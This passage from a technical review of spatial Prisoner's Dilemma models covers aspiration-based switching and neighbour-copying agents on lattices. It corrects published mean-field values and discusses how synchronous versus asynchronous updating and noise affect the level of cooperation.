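Only the sign of an agent's total payoff matters, so a change in τ has no effect unless it changes that sign. If k of an agent's z neighbours play the opposite action, a cooperator earns (z − k) − τk and a defector earns the negative of that, τk − (z − k). Both totals are 0 at τ = (z − k)/k.

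For four neighbours, this gives thresholds of 3, 1 and 1/3 when k is 1, 2 and 3. Since τ is above 1, behaviour can change only at τ = 3. Below 3, a cooperator keeps cooperating if at least three neighbours cooperate, and a defector keeps defecting if at least two do. Above 3, a cooperator keeps cooperating only if all four neighbours cooperate, and a defector keeps defecting if at least one does. For eight neighbours, the same formula gives thresholds of 7, 3 and 5/3.

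The standard payoffs do not belong to this family, but they can lead to the same behaviour. With a reference payoff of 2.25 a game, an agent with four neighbours needs a total of 9 to match the reference. A cooperator with three cooperating neighbours earns exactly 9, and a defector with one cooperating neighbour earns 8. If a payoff equal to the reference counts as good, as it did in Fort's first model, these agents act as they would with τ below 3.

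Counting neighbours also explains sudden steps in other lattice models. In *Win-stay-lose-learn promotes cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game* (2012), dissatisfied agents copy a neighbour instead of switching. Each agent has four neighbours, and the reference payoff is A per neighbour. A defector earns b from each cooperating neighbour and nothing from the others, so a defector with one cooperating neighbour is satisfied only if b is at least 4A. For A = 0.4 this predicts a step at b = 1.6, which the simulations confirm.

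### Cooperation in the simulations

Fort and Viola started each agent at random as a cooperator or a defector, usually on a 100 by 100 lattice, and averaged 100 runs. With four neighbours and synchronous updating, c settled at 0.485 for τ below 3 and at 0.280 above it. With eight neighbours, c fell in three steps, from 0.563 for the smallest values of τ to 0.320 for the largest. With twelve neighbours, c was about 0.8, but only for τ below 7/5. A larger neighbourhood can support more cooperation, but over a narrower range of temptations.

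Asynchronous updating lowered these figures considerably. With four neighbours, c was about 0.34 below the threshold and 0.23 above it.

### Recalculating the mean-field values

Fort and Viola compared their simulations with a mean-field calculation, which again balances the flows into and out of cooperation. For four neighbours, they calculated 0.430 and 0.342. These values are wrong because the equations in the appendix include each number of cooperating neighbours only once, regardless of how many ways the neighbours can be arranged. For example, an agent can have exactly one cooperating neighbour in four ways and exactly two in six. At c = 1/2, the published probabilities of having zero to four cooperating neighbours therefore add up to 5/16 instead of 1.

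The corrected calculation, made for this report, starts with τ below 3. Cooperators switch if at least two neighbours defect, and defectors switch if at most one neighbour cooperates. The population is in balance when

c[6c²(1−c)² + 4c(1−c)³ + (1−c)⁴] = (1−c)[4c(1−c)³ + (1−c)⁴].

Dividing by (1−c)² and collecting terms gives 7c² = 1, so c = 1/√7, or about 0.378. For τ above 3, only cooperators with four cooperating neighbours keep cooperating, and only defectors with four defecting neighbours switch. Switching in the two directions balances when c(1 − c⁴) = (1−c)⁵, which gives c ≈ 0.245.

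| Neighbours | τ | Synchronous simulation | Published mean field | Corrected mean field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 to 3 | 0.485 | 0.430 | 0.378 |
| 4 | Above 3 | 0.280 | 0.342 | 0.245 |
| 8 | 1 to 5/3 | 0.563 | 0.461 | 0.412 |
| 8 | 5/3 to 3 | 0.436 | 0.420 | 0.328 |
| 8 | 3 to 7 | 0.366 | 0.386 | 0.258 |
| 8 | Above 7 | 0.320 | 0.334 | 0.176 |

The corrected values for four neighbours are close to the asynchronous simulation results of 0.34 and 0.23, but further than the published values from most of the synchronous results. With the missing weights included, the mean-field calculation falls short of the synchronous results by 0.11 and 0.04 for four neighbours and by 0.11 to 0.15 for eight, so it does not become more accurate as the number of neighbours grows. Fort and Viola's conclusion that it does resulted from the missing weights.

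There is a good reason why the calculation should suit asynchronous updating better. If agents revise one at a time, c changes gradually and stops when the two flows balance. If they all revise at once, c jumps, and it can jump too far. For τ below 3, the share of cooperators in the next round is

c + (1−c)²(1 − 7c²).

Very close to the balance point, any excess becomes a shortfall about 5% larger in the next round, so c doesn't settle there and ends up alternating between roughly 0.33 and 0.43. For τ above 3, the next share is c⁵ + (1−c)⁵, and an excess of 0.01 becomes a shortfall of 0.016. Starting from 0.1, c moves to 0.59, 0.08, 0.65 and 0.12. This is similar to the lattice, which Fort and Viola report is periodic with a very short period above τ = 3.

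However, overshooting cannot explain why synchronous agents cooperate so much at low τ. If neighbours were drawn at random, more cooperators than defectors would switch whenever c was one half or more, so the balance would lie below one half. For twelve neighbours and τ below 7/5, it would be about 0.43, but the simulations gave 0.8. The difference must come from the way agents arrange themselves on the lattice.

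### Why switching together helps cooperators

The simplest example is a lattice of all defectors. Everyone has a negative total, so under synchronous updating everyone switches to cooperation in the next round and stays there. Under asynchronous updating, one agent switches first and has four defecting neighbours. If τ is above 3, one cooperating neighbour is enough to satisfy a defector, so all four are now satisfied, and the lone cooperator switches back when its turn comes.

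Wu and Rong (2014), in *Boosting cooperation by involving extortion in spatial Prisoner's dilemma*, found the same contrast in a noisy model on a 201 by 201 lattice. A cooperator gives up b − 1 for each neighbour, and the neighbour gains b, so two cooperators get 1 each from their interaction and two defectors get 0. An agent compares its total payoff with 4A, where A is the reference payoff per neighbour, and switches with a probability that rises smoothly as the total falls.

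When A is very low, almost everyone is satisfied and the starting mixture hardly changes. When A is very high, everyone is dissatisfied and switches continually. In both cases c is about one half. Moderate values of A raise cooperation under synchronous updating, in some cases to 100% for b = 1.1, but lower it under asynchronous updating, where c stays below one half for all A from 0 to 1.

Wu and Rong explain this by what happens to clusters. If the defectors in a cluster switch together, they become a cluster of cooperators who support each other. If they switch one at a time, Wu and Rong say, defectors inside the cluster have little incentive to change, and any that do are exploited by their neighbours. They are right about the exploitation, but the claim about incentive conflicts with their own formula. Suppose b = 1.1 and A = 0.2, so that an agent needs a payoff of 0.8 to be satisfied.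 A defector surrounded by defectors earns 0 and switches with a probability of more than 0.999. It then earns −0.4 and almost certainly switches back. Meanwhile, each of its neighbours earns 1.1 from it and switches with a probability of only about 0.05. Defectors inside a cluster therefore do try cooperating, but their attempts fail because their neighbours don't join them.

The lattice model also differs from the pairwise models of earlier sections, in which two defectors who met switched together, even in an asynchronous population. When only one agent on the lattice revises at a time, a defector switches alone.

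### Patterns in which everyone is satisfied

The pairwise switching rule eventually leads any connected population to full cooperation, but on Fort and Viola's lattice a population can also stop changing while some agents still defect. With four neighbours per agent, a lone defector among cooperators earns 4τ and keeps defecting. Each of its neighbours earns 3 − τ. If τ is below 3, this payoff is positive and they keep cooperating. If τ is above 3, it is negative, so they switch and defection spreads.

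Fort and Viola found that small lattices often reached mixed patterns in which every agent was satisfied, such as one on a 6 by 6 lattice, but larger lattices did not. Their explanation is that such patterns make up a smaller share of all possible patterns as the lattice grows, and that a deterministic rule may not lead to them.

They describe these patterns as Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody could earn more without somebody else earning less, but this is not always true. Suppose τ is 1.5 and exactly two agents defect, side by side. Each defector earns 3.5, their six cooperating neighbours earn 1.5 each, and everybody else earns 4. Agents check only whether their own total is positive, so all are satisfied and nobody switches. Yet if the two defectors cooperated, every agent would earn 4.

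### Clusters and self-organised criticality

Fort and Viola were at least as interested in the shapes that defectors and cooperators form as in their numbers. A cluster is a group of agents with the same action, linked through neighbours. With four neighbours, synchronous updating and τ below 3, the number of defector clusters of a given size follows a power law with an exponent of about −1.79. Clusters twice as large are therefore about 3.5 times as rare, and this held over sizes spanning a factor of roughly 100. Cooperator clusters followed the pattern less closely.

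Some defector clusters also stretched across the whole lattice, although only about 51.5% of agents defected. If agents defected independently of each other, such clusters would normally appear only above the percolation threshold of about 59.3% defectors. Fort and Viola point out that this threshold moves when neighbours' actions are correlated. They also note that defectors can form thinner clusters because a defector needs two cooperating neighbours to be satisfied, while a cooperator needs three.

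A straight line of defectors, one agent wide, is a simple example. Each defector has two cooperating neighbours and keeps defecting. The cooperators alongside have only one defecting neighbour each, so they keep cooperating. Such a line could cross a 100 by 100 lattice with only 1% of agents defecting. The defector clusters in the simulations were also thin. About 86% of the agents in a typical cluster had a cooperating neighbour, which leaves 14% in the interior (Fort and Viola print 16%, apparently a slip).

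With eight neighbours, both kinds of cluster followed a power law with an exponent of about −1.62 when τ was below 5/3. When τ was between 5/3 and 3, the power law was clear only for defectors, with an exponent of about −1.98. The power law became less distinct between 3 and 7 and disappeared above 7.

Fort and Viola suggest that these findings may be signs of self-organised criticality, in which some systems reach a critical point, where patterns and disturbances of every size occur, without anyone adjusting a parameter. They found further evidence in the fluctuations of c, whose strength at different frequencies followed another power law for the same values of τ. They found no power laws when the agents played two other games, so the synchronous rule does not produce them automatically.

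Fort and Viola stress that the power laws hold over whole ranges of τ, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because a four-neighbour agent follows the same rule for every τ between 1 and 3. Simulations at τ = 1.5 and τ = 2.5 are therefore two runs of the same model. One of their robustness checks has the same problem. They replaced S = −τ with S = τ/2 − 3 and again found power laws at low τ, but for τ between 1 and 3 this change leaves the sign of every total the same, so the agents follow the same rule as before.

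The evidence from fluctuations comes from the transitional period, in runs that began with c at 0.1 to lengthen that period. It therefore describes how the population approaches its final state, whereas self-organised criticality usually refers to the final state itself. Cluster sizes can also follow a power law without any self-organisation. This happens, with an exponent of about −2.05, if agents choose their actions at random and the share of defectors happens to be at the percolation threshold.

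The most serious problem is that the power laws for both clusters and fluctuations disappear under asynchronous updating, with either neighbourhood size. The synchronous automaton may still be critical, but Huberman and Glance's objection to a global clock applies to it, so the result probably has little bearing on switching agents in general.

### Noise

Fort and Viola suggested that a little randomness in the rule might help large lattices reach patterns that satisfy everyone. Later researchers added noise, though mostly for other reasons. In *Cooperation transitions in social games induced by aspiration-driven players* (2023), Aguilar-Janita, Khalil and colleagues studied a randomly mixed population, where small changes in the payoffs or the reference payoff could make cooperation jump. They extended the model to lattices and other networks in *Cooperation, satisfaction, and rationality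 in social games on complex networks* (2025).

In the 2025 model, an agent compares its average payoff per neighbour with a reference payoff m. A parameter θ, called an effective temperature, controls how reliably the agent acts on the comparison. At θ = 0 it switches only if its average is below m, and at very high θ it switches with a probability of about one half. With θ = 0, m = 0 and Fort and Viola's payoffs, the model is the same as their automaton, except that an agent earning exactly m always keeps its action.

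The threshold at τ = 3 is also a special case of a result by Aguilar-Janita and colleagues, who show that a cooperator with k neighbours, one of whom defects, stays satisfied if (S − m)/|R − m| is at least 1 − k. With Fort and Viola's payoffs and four neighbours, this condition becomes τ ≤ 3.

Without noise, different starting patterns can lead to different absorbing states in which everyone is satisfied, so the final level of cooperation can depend on the starting pattern. With any positive noise θ, even satisfied agents sometimes switch, so no state is absorbing and the population has a single long-run distribution. For moderate reference payoffs, cooperation varies non-monotonically with θ, but enough noise always brings it to one half.

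These results do not show that noise restores cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When agents make few errors and the reference payoff is low, they mostly keep their initial actions, so the level of cooperation depends on the starting mixture. With a moderate reference payoff, Aguilar-Janita and colleagues found that such agents could reach substantial cooperation on a network with synchronous updating. This agrees with Wu and Rong's result on update order. Both update orders have the same states in which every agent is satisfied, so they differ in which of these states a population can reach. However, many of the 2025 simulations had only 100 agents, and small lattices settle into such states more easily than large ones.

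Aguilar-Janita and colleagues also argue that synchronous updating shouldn't be dismissed as artificial, because experiments with people use it more often than asynchronous updating. Participants usually all choose at the same time in each round. Synchronous updating is therefore reasonable in a model of a laboratory session, even if it isn't in a model of a society.

### Changing the reference payoff or adding an action

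Cooperation can survive on a lattice with asynchronous updating and a reference payoff that isn't fixed in advance. In the model by Amaral and colleagues, described earlier for random mixing, each agent on the lattice compares its total payoff with the average total of its neighbours. With R = 1, S = P = 0 and a noise parameter of 0.1, cooperation never disappeared, however large the temptation. The lowest level of cooperation in any game they simulated was about 0.2.

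Their mean-field calculation includes the arrangement weights that Fort and Viola left out. For a very large temptation and almost no noise, it gives c ≈ 0.209, but the last term of the equation is incorrect. Under their own payoff formulas, a cooperator in this limit is dissatisfied if any neighbour defects, and a defector is dissatisfied only if all four defect. These are the conditions in Fort and Viola's automaton above τ = 3, so the answer should again be 0.245. Cooperation still survives after the correction, so their main conclusion holds.

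Cooperators survive here without forming large clusters. A cooperator surrounded by defectors earns 0 while its neighbours each earn T, so it is likely to switch to defection. The defectors two steps away also earn 0 and can see that a neighbour earns T, so they are likely to switch to cooperation. Cooperation therefore skips the immediate neighbours, and the lattice fills with small checkerboard patterns. Because large clusters play no role, replacing the lattice with a scale-free network made little difference.

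Wu and Rong obtained checkerboards by adding a third action, extortion. In repeated games, an extortioner adjusts its moves so that its gain is a fixed multiple of its partner's. With b = 1.2, an extortioner earns 1.05 from a cooperator, which still earns 0.7, while two extortioners earn nothing from each other, so cooperators and extortioners can satisfy each other when they alternate on the lattice. With extortion added, moderate reference payoffs raised cooperation under both update orders. Wu and Rong treat extortion as a fixed action with fixed payoffs, but those payoffs are long-run averages from a game between players who remember the last round, so the result does not show that memoryless agents could do the same.

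Amaral and colleagues ran a copying rule on the same lattice for comparison. With S = P = 0, it supported more cooperation than switching when the temptation T was low, but cooperators died out once T passed about 1.04. *The Cooperation Ceiling* proves that, in randomly mixed populations of unequal players, a broad class of copying rules has an upper limit on cooperation that rules based on an agent's own payoffs can exceed. The theorem does not cover an advantage that copying agents have on a lattice, where cooperators can gather in compact islands and get most of their payoff from each other.

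## Copying successful neighbours on a lattice

In a mixed population, copying destroys cooperation because defectors earn more than cooperators on average. The average matters less on a lattice, where agents copy only their neighbours and a cooperator in the middle of a cluster can earn more than the defectors around the cluster. Martin Nowak and Robert May showed in 1992 that cooperation can survive indefinitely this way, even though their agents could start cooperating only by copying a cooperator.

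Axelrod had already come close to this result. When he let a permanent defector invade a grid of tit-for-tat players, islands of cooperators survived, although each pair played only 1.5 rounds on average (Nowak and Sigmund, *Games on Grids*, 1999). Nowak and May removed the repetition.

### Nowak and May's model

Each site of a square lattice holds one agent, which either cooperates with all its neighbours or defects against all of them. It plays its eight neighbours once each and adds up the payoffs. Then it takes the action of the highest earner among its neighbours and itself. All agents update their actions at the same time.

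The payoffs are R = 1, P = S = 0 and T = b, with b usually between 1 and 2. An agent's total is therefore the number of its cooperating neighbours, multiplied by b if the agent defects. In some versions each agent also plays itself, which adds one point to a cooperator's total and nothing to a defector's. Because the totals take few values, the behaviour of the population can change only when b passes certain fractions, such as 3/2, 8/5 and 5/3.

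A lattice with cooperators on the left half and defectors on the right shows how cooperators survive. A cooperator at the edge has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5. The defector facing it has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3b. A cooperator one column behind the edge has eight cooperating neighbours and earns 8.

If b is below 5/3, the edge cooperators earn more than the edge defectors, so the defectors copy them and the edge advances by one column a round. If b is between 5/3 and 8/3, the edge defectors earn more than the edge cooperators. But each edge cooperator also has neighbours behind it that earn 8, more than any neighbouring defector, so it copies them and keeps cooperating. The edge then stays where it is. It retreats only if b is above 8/3.

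Small blocks lack this support. In a 2 by 2 block, each cooperator earns 3 and the highest-earning defectors next to the block earn 2b, so the block grows if b < 3/2 and disappears in one round if b > 3/2. The centre of a 3 by 3 block earns 8, so the block survives up to b = 8/3. A lone cooperator earns 0 and always disappears.

Defectors have their own advantage, at corners. A defector at the corner of a square of defectors touches five cooperators and earns 5b. When b is above 8/5 this is more than 8, the most a cooperator can earn, so the square grows at its corners. Nowak (2006), in *Spatial Games*, combines the two conditions into three ranges:

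| b | Cooperators at a straight edge | Defectors at a corner | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8/5 | Advance | Do not advance | Mostly cooperators, with lines or networks of defectors |
| 8/5 to 5/3 | Advance | Advance | Constantly changing clusters, c about 0.30 |
| 5/3 to 2 | Hold | Advance | Mostly defectors, with static clusters of cooperators |

In the middle range, nearly every starting pattern leads to the same level of cooperation. In the other two, the final level depends strongly on the start. If agents also play themselves, the middle range moves to between 9/5 and 2, and c settles at about 0.318. (At one point Nowak compares the defectors' payoffs with 9 and 6, which belong to the version with self-play. The ranges in the table are correct for the version without it, where the figures are 8 and 5.)

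Cooperators can also spread from very small groups. When b is between 3/2 and 5/3, a group of ten cooperators in the right shape moves across a lattice of defectors without growing. If two such groups collide, the cooperators can expand to fill much of the lattice.

### A weak dilemma

These results come from an unusually mild game in which P = S, so a cooperator that meets a defector would earn no more by defecting. *Games on Grids* describes it as the limiting case between the Prisoner's Dilemma and the snowdrift game, and *Spatial chaos in the Prisoner’s Dilemma* calls it a weak Prisoner's Dilemma.

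The standard payoffs are harsher. Here is what agents earn with them at a straight edge and around a 2 by 2 block of cooperators:

| | Four neighbours | Eight neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator at a straight edge | 9 | 15 |
| Defector facing it | 8 | 20 |
| Cooperator behind the edge | 12 | 24 |
| Cooperator in a 2 by 2 block | 6 | 9 |
| Best-placed defector next to the block | 8 | 16 |

With eight neighbours, a straight edge between cooperators and defectors does not move, so blocks of cooperators at least 3 by 3 can survive among defectors. With four neighbours, cooperators advance along a straight edge, because a cooperator there scores 9 and the defector facing it scores 8, but small blocks of cooperators die out and larger ones cannot grow at their corners. Fort reports that ordinary copying with the standard payoffs and four neighbours ends in full defection.

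Hauert (2002), in *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games*, gives a general condition that agrees with Fort. With payoffs scaled so that R = 1 and P = 0, the corners of a cluster of cooperators grow on a four-neighbour lattice only if T < 2 + 2S. A defector next to the corner earns T, and the corner cooperator earns 2 + 2S. The standard payoffs become T = 2 and S = −0.5 on this scale, so the condition fails because 2 + 2S is only 1.

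Cooperation can survive in one case, which depends on how agents handle a tie. A 3 by 3 block of cooperators surrounded by defectors first grows by one agent on each side, into a diamond of 13. The defectors in the notches of the diamond now touch two cooperators and earn 12, as much as the cooperators inside. The diamond lasts forever if agents keep their action when the best earners are tied, as they do in Hauert's simulations, but it can break up if they choose at random between the tied actions. Hauert found that clusters with only diagonal edges are stable for T between 1 and 2, and that they often form when 80% of agents cooperate at the start. The standard payoffs lie at the upper end of that range, so full defection is likely but not certain.

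### Huberman and Glance's objection

Cooperation in Nowak and May's model collapsed when Huberman and Glance updated one agent at a time. They started with a single defector in the centre of a 99 by 99 lattice, and every agent was defecting within about a hundred generations. With synchronous updating, the same start produced the symmetrical, ever-changing pattern that Nowak and May had reported. According to Huberman and Glance, asynchronous updating led to full defection whenever the starting pattern contained at least one defector.

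The payoffs at a straight edge help to explain the difference between synchronous and asynchronous updating. Huberman and Glance let agents play themselves, in which case the ever-changing patterns occur only when b is between 9/5 and 2. A cooperator at the edge earns 6 and a defector there earns 3b, which is less than 6, so under synchronous updating the whole column of defectors switches together. Under asynchronous updating one defector switches first. The defectors on either side of it then have four cooperating neighbours each and earn 4b, which is at least 7.2. The highest-earning cooperator next to the new cooperator earns only 7, so the new cooperator switches back at its next update. A defector at a corner earns 5b, more than any cooperator, so it can convert a neighbour on its own.

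Cooperators on this lattice therefore depend on moving together, like the switching agents in Fort and Viola's automaton.

Nowak and his colleagues replied that Huberman and Glance had tested only a small part of the possible range. In Nowak's example, where b is 1.59 and agents do not play themselves, a 3 by 3 block of cooperators takes over territory from defectors even under asynchronous updating. A defector that touches five cooperators earns 7.95, just below the 8 earned by a cooperator inside the block.

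They also replaced the strict rule with a probabilistic one. If agent i has total payoff A_i, the chance that a site goes to a cooperator is the sum of A_i^m over the cooperators in its neighbourhood, divided by the same sum over all agents in the neighbourhood. When m is very large, the site always goes to the highest earner, as before. When m is 1, chances are proportional to payoffs, and when m is 0, payoffs do not matter. Nowak and Sigmund report that for very large m and high temptations, cooperation does need synchronous updating. For m = 1, asynchronous updating supports cooperation over a wider range of b than synchronous updating, but both ranges are small.

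That reply only weakens the objection, because Huberman and Glance are right in the range where the famous constant of 0.318 occurs. Mukherji and colleagues also tested the model with small errors, for example by letting agents occasionally choose at random or fail to update. *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice* (Szabó and Tőke, 1998) reports that such random elements eliminated cooperation for b between 9/5 and 2.

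Later researchers asked how much the update order matters, rather than which order is correct. *ASD and the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game* argues that updating all agents at once is as artificial as updating them one at a time, and tests rules that update some of the agents at each step. Grilo and Correia varied the network, the share of agents updating together and how strictly agents copied the best earner. Across these cases, asynchronous updating usually led to more cooperation than synchronous updating. Huberman and Glance found that cooperation rose again in their asynchronous version if agents reacted to out-of-date payoffs, and that longer delays raised it further.

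### Copying with noise

Physicists mostly study the Fermi rule, introduced earlier, and write it with a noise level K = 1/β. A randomly chosen agent x picks one neighbour y at random and copies it with probability

1/(1 + exp[(U_x − U_y)/K]),

where U_x and U_y are their total payoffs. If y earned one point more, x copies it almost certainly at K = 0.1, with probability 0.92 at K = 0.4 and with probability 0.70 at K = 1.2. If y earned one point less, the last two probabilities are 0.08 and 0.30.

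The change matters even when K is very small, because an agent now looks at one neighbour instead of all of them. In Nowak and May's model, an edge cooperator keeps cooperating when b is above 5/3 because it sees higher-scoring cooperators behind it. Under the noisy rule, it sometimes compares itself only with the defector in front of it, which scores higher than it does, and copies it.

Szabó and Tőke simulated this rule on square lattices of between 200 by 200 and 1,000 by 1,000 agents. Each agent played its four nearest neighbours and itself, with Nowak and May's payoffs. As b rises, everyone cooperates at first, then cooperators and defectors coexist, and finally everyone defects. At K = 0.5, coexistence begins at b = 1.269 and ends at b = 1.664. At K = 0.1, coexistence lasts until b = 1.847, and c is about 0.515 at b = 1.4.

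Full cooperation at a b above 1 is surprising, because a lone defector among cooperators earns 4b, while each of its neighbours earns only 4, including the point from playing itself. But once a neighbour copies the defector, each of the two defectors touches only three cooperators and earns 3b, while the cooperators next to them still earn 4. If b is below 4/3, one of the defectors soon returns to cooperation. The pair can then form again in a slightly different place, so small groups of defectors wander around the lattice. When two groups meet, they can merge into one, and over time the groups die out.

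At the other end, cooperators survive as scattered colonies that move, merge, split and sometimes vanish. Szabó and Tőke found that just below the upper threshold b_c2, the share of cooperators follows

c ∝ (b_c2 − b)^β.

Here β is an exponent, unrelated to the sensitivity in the Fermi rule. They measured it as 0.56 at K = 0.1 and 0.59 at K = 0.5, each with an uncertainty of 0.03. Both values match the exponent of about 0.58 for directed percolation in two dimensions, which describes how something that spreads only by contact, such as an infection with no outside source, typically dies out. Halving the distance to the threshold therefore reduces cooperation by about a third, and the decline is steeper closer to the threshold.

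The match makes sense because a cooperator can arise only next to another cooperator. It also means the exponent should be the same for many other copying rules, though the thresholds are much less general.

### The effect of self-play and of K

Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki (2005) removed self-play in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*. Much less cooperation survives without it. Amaral and colleagues' copying agents, which also had no self-play, stopped cooperating once T passed about 1.04, whereas Szabó and Tőke's agents, with self-play and K = 0.1, kept some cooperation up to 1.85. Self-play gives each cooperator one extra point, which is a large addition when it can earn at most 4 from its neighbours. Without that point, the cooperators next to a pair of defectors earn 3, which is less than the defectors' 3b for every b above 1, so the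 mechanism that removes small gangs also fails.

On the square lattice without self-play, the threshold is highest at a noise level K of about 0.32. It falls towards 1 as K approaches 0 or becomes very large. For a fixed b slightly above 1, raising the noise from zero can therefore first allow cooperation to survive and later eliminate it. High noise is harmful probably because agents who copy almost at random break up clusters of cooperators. It is less obvious why low noise is harmful, and this effect depends on the shape of the lattice.

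Suppose each agent on the lattice has four neighbours, and a defector next to a 2 by 2 block of cooperators switches to cooperation. The defector that touches both the new cooperator and the block now earns 2b. Its two cooperating neighbours earn 1 and 2, so it has no reason to copy either of them, however small the temptation. One cooperator in the block earns 3, but it is not a neighbour of this defector.

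The Kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles that meet at their corners, also gives every agent four neighbours. Suppose all three agents in one triangle cooperate, and a defector in an adjoining triangle starts cooperating too. The remaining defector in the adjoining triangle earns 2b. Its neighbour at the corner shared by the two triangles has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3, so the defector will switch if b is below 3/2. Szabó and colleagues found this same threshold on the Kagome lattice as the noise K approaches 0, and it only falls as K increases.

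Szabó and colleagues suggest that cooperation survives without noise on lattices where overlapping triangles span the whole system. Their preliminary simulations supported this for a triangular lattice and for a square lattice with eight neighbours. On cubic and honeycomb lattices, which have no triangles, cooperators died out as the noise level K approached 0.

### Mean field, pair approximation and simulation

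A mean-field calculation for this rule predicts a sudden step at b = 1. If partners are random draws from the population and S is almost 0, a cooperator with z neighbours earns zc on average and a defector earns zcb. The share of cooperators then changes at the rate

dc/dt = −c(1 − c) tanh[zc(b − 1)/(2K)].

This is positive when b is below 1 and negative when b is above 1, for every K. The noise affects only how fast the population reaches full cooperation or full defection.

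Pair approximation, the next refinement, tracks how often two neighbours are both cooperators, both defectors or one of each, and treats everything further away as independent. Because it accounts for cooperators' tendency to have cooperating neighbours, it correctly predicts coexistence on the square lattice. But it puts the threshold much too high. As K approaches 0, it predicts that cooperation lasts until b = 2, while the simulated threshold falls to 1.

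The two methods therefore err in opposite directions. The mean-field calculation ignores clusters, while pair approximation misses details at their edges, such as the defector beside the newcomer in the example above. Szabó and colleagues got the general shape right only when they calculated the probabilities of whole patterns on blocks of 2 by 2 or 3 by 3 sites. The earlier estimate that switching agents on a large grid with four neighbours would settle at 60% cooperation may also be wrong, because it relied on similar reasoning about pairs.

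Approximations based on larger blocks of sites are also inaccurate near the thresholds. In Szabó and Tőke's model, the four-site and six-site approximations predict that cooperation falls linearly to zero as b rises, and the five-site approximation predicts a sudden drop. The simulations show neither, because colonies near extinction vary over distances much longer than any of these blocks.

### When a lattice reduces cooperation

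In the snowdrift game, being exploited is better than mutual defection, so T > R > S > P. The name comes from two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would rather the other dug, but would dig alone rather than stay stuck. With R = 3, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 0, in a mixed population where a fraction c cooperate, a cooperator earns 1 + 2c on average and a defector 4c, so copying leads to c = 1/2 even without a lattice.

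Hauert and Michael Doebeli found that placing the players on a lattice can push cooperation below that level. In this game, a player does best by doing the opposite of its neighbours, so cooperators do not form compact blocks. In the simulations on EvoLudo, Hauert's website of interactive tutorials, defectors reduce them to thin, branching clusters. According to the website, this result holds for synchronous and asynchronous updating and for square, triangular and hexagonal lattices.

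A lattice does not reduce cooperation under every copying rule. *Games on Grids* describes an earlier study by Killingback and Doebeli in which a lattice left fewer defectors in the same game than a mixed population would have. In Hauert's 2002 comparison, the lattice sometimes raised cooperation but more often lowered it, depending on the payoffs and on how much chance the rule involved. The order of births and deaths also matters. According to EvoLudo's *Social Dilemmas*, the harmful effects of space almost disappear if a random agent dies first and its neighbours then compete for the empty site.

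In the same comparison, Hauert simulated the Prisoner's Dilemma on a 51 by 51 lattice under unconditional imitation, proportional imitation and a rule by which agents copied anyone nearby with a probability proportional to that agent's payoff. Cooperators gained from the lattice only in a small range of payoffs, which shrank as the rule became more random. Under the last rule they hardly survived. The benefit may be even smaller than these results suggest, because Hauert measured c after only 24 generations and acknowledges that the method tends to overestimate the rarer action.

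Nowak and his colleagues found cases in which cooperators died out even though they consistently earned more than defectors on average. Cooperators at the edge could copy only the defectors next to them, and those few defectors earned the most. Leaving the sites of poor agents empty helped cooperators. Defectors ruined their own surroundings, as in Epstein's model, and cooperators moved into the gaps, even at very high temptations.

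### Links to the whole population and later lattice results

Real groups are rarely either fully mixed or fully local. *Mean-field interactions in evolutionary spatial games* (Antonov, Burovski and Shchur, 2021) adds a payoff term for the whole population to the version of Nowak and May's model without self-play, though agents still copy only their neighbours. A cooperator receives an extra c and a defector an extra bc, the average payoff each would get from one more game with a random member of the population.

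The extra game changes little outside the range from b = 3/2 to b = 5/3. Inside it, the original model has sudden jumps in cooperation, and the new version changes smoothly:

| b | Cooperation with the extra game |
|---|---|
| 1.522 to 1.566 | Falls from 0.74 to 0.30 |
| 1.566 to 1.606 | Stays at about 0.30 |
| 1.606 to 1.618 | Falls from 0.30 to 0.23 |

The corner condition explains the first decline. Defectors at a corner now advance if b is greater than (8 + c)/(5 + c), a limit that falls as c rises. If cooperation rises, defectors start to advance and reduce it, and if it falls, they stop. The population therefore stays close to the value of c at which b equals the limit. The limit for a straight edge, (5 + c)/(3 + c), produces the second decline in the same way.

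A weak link to the whole population therefore does not destroy cooperation on a lattice. But Antonov and colleagues tested only one link strength, in which eight of an agent's nine games are local, so their result does not show how much mixing is possible before cooperation collapses.

Flores, Amaral and colleagues (2022) compared seven lattices under the noisy rule in *Cooperation in regular lattices*. Their main results are for a public goods game, in which each agent's group is itself and its neighbours. Cooperators contribute to a pot, which is multiplied by r and shared equally among the group. When an agent earns only from its own group, its payoff is the same as in a Prisoner's Dilemma where agents also play themselves and a cooperator gives its partner r times what it gives up.

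With almost no noise, cooperators and defectors coexisted on the triangular lattice and the eight-neighbour square lattice when r was between half the group size and the full group size. With eight neighbours, the group has nine members, so a cooperator's help had to be worth at least 4.5 times its cost. Above 9, there is no dilemma, because a cooperator's game with itself covers all its costs. On the four-neighbour square lattice, cooperators died out whenever there was a dilemma. More noise allowed some coexistence on every lattice. In two dimensions, lattices with more neighbours had more cooperation for the same ratio of r to group size, and cooperation was especially high on lattices where neighbours share neighbours. The effect of shared neighbours fits the earlier finding about triangles.

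In *Temporal assortment of cooperators in the spatial prisoner's dilemma*, Johnson and Smirnov (2021) let selection act on when agents play as well as how they play. Each agent acts in one of several time slots. Cooperators spread even under some settings where a lattice alone would not have supported them. The agents still have no memory, but the time slots give cooperators another way to separate from defectors.

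### People on lattices and networks

All these models assume that agents copy neighbours who earn more. Experiments with people can test both that assumption and the level of cooperation the models predict. Arne Traulsen and colleagues placed groups of 16 people on 4 by 4 lattices, Jelena Grujić and colleagues placed 169 people on a 13 by 13 lattice, and Carlos Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues placed 625 people on a lattice and another 604 on an irregular network.

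The lattice did not sustain cooperation in the largest experiment. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (Realpe-Gómez, Andrighetto and colleagues, 2016) reports that cooperation among the 625 players on the lattice fell from 60% to around 35% over 52 rounds. Cooperation reached a similar level on the irregular network, although players there had very different numbers of neighbours.

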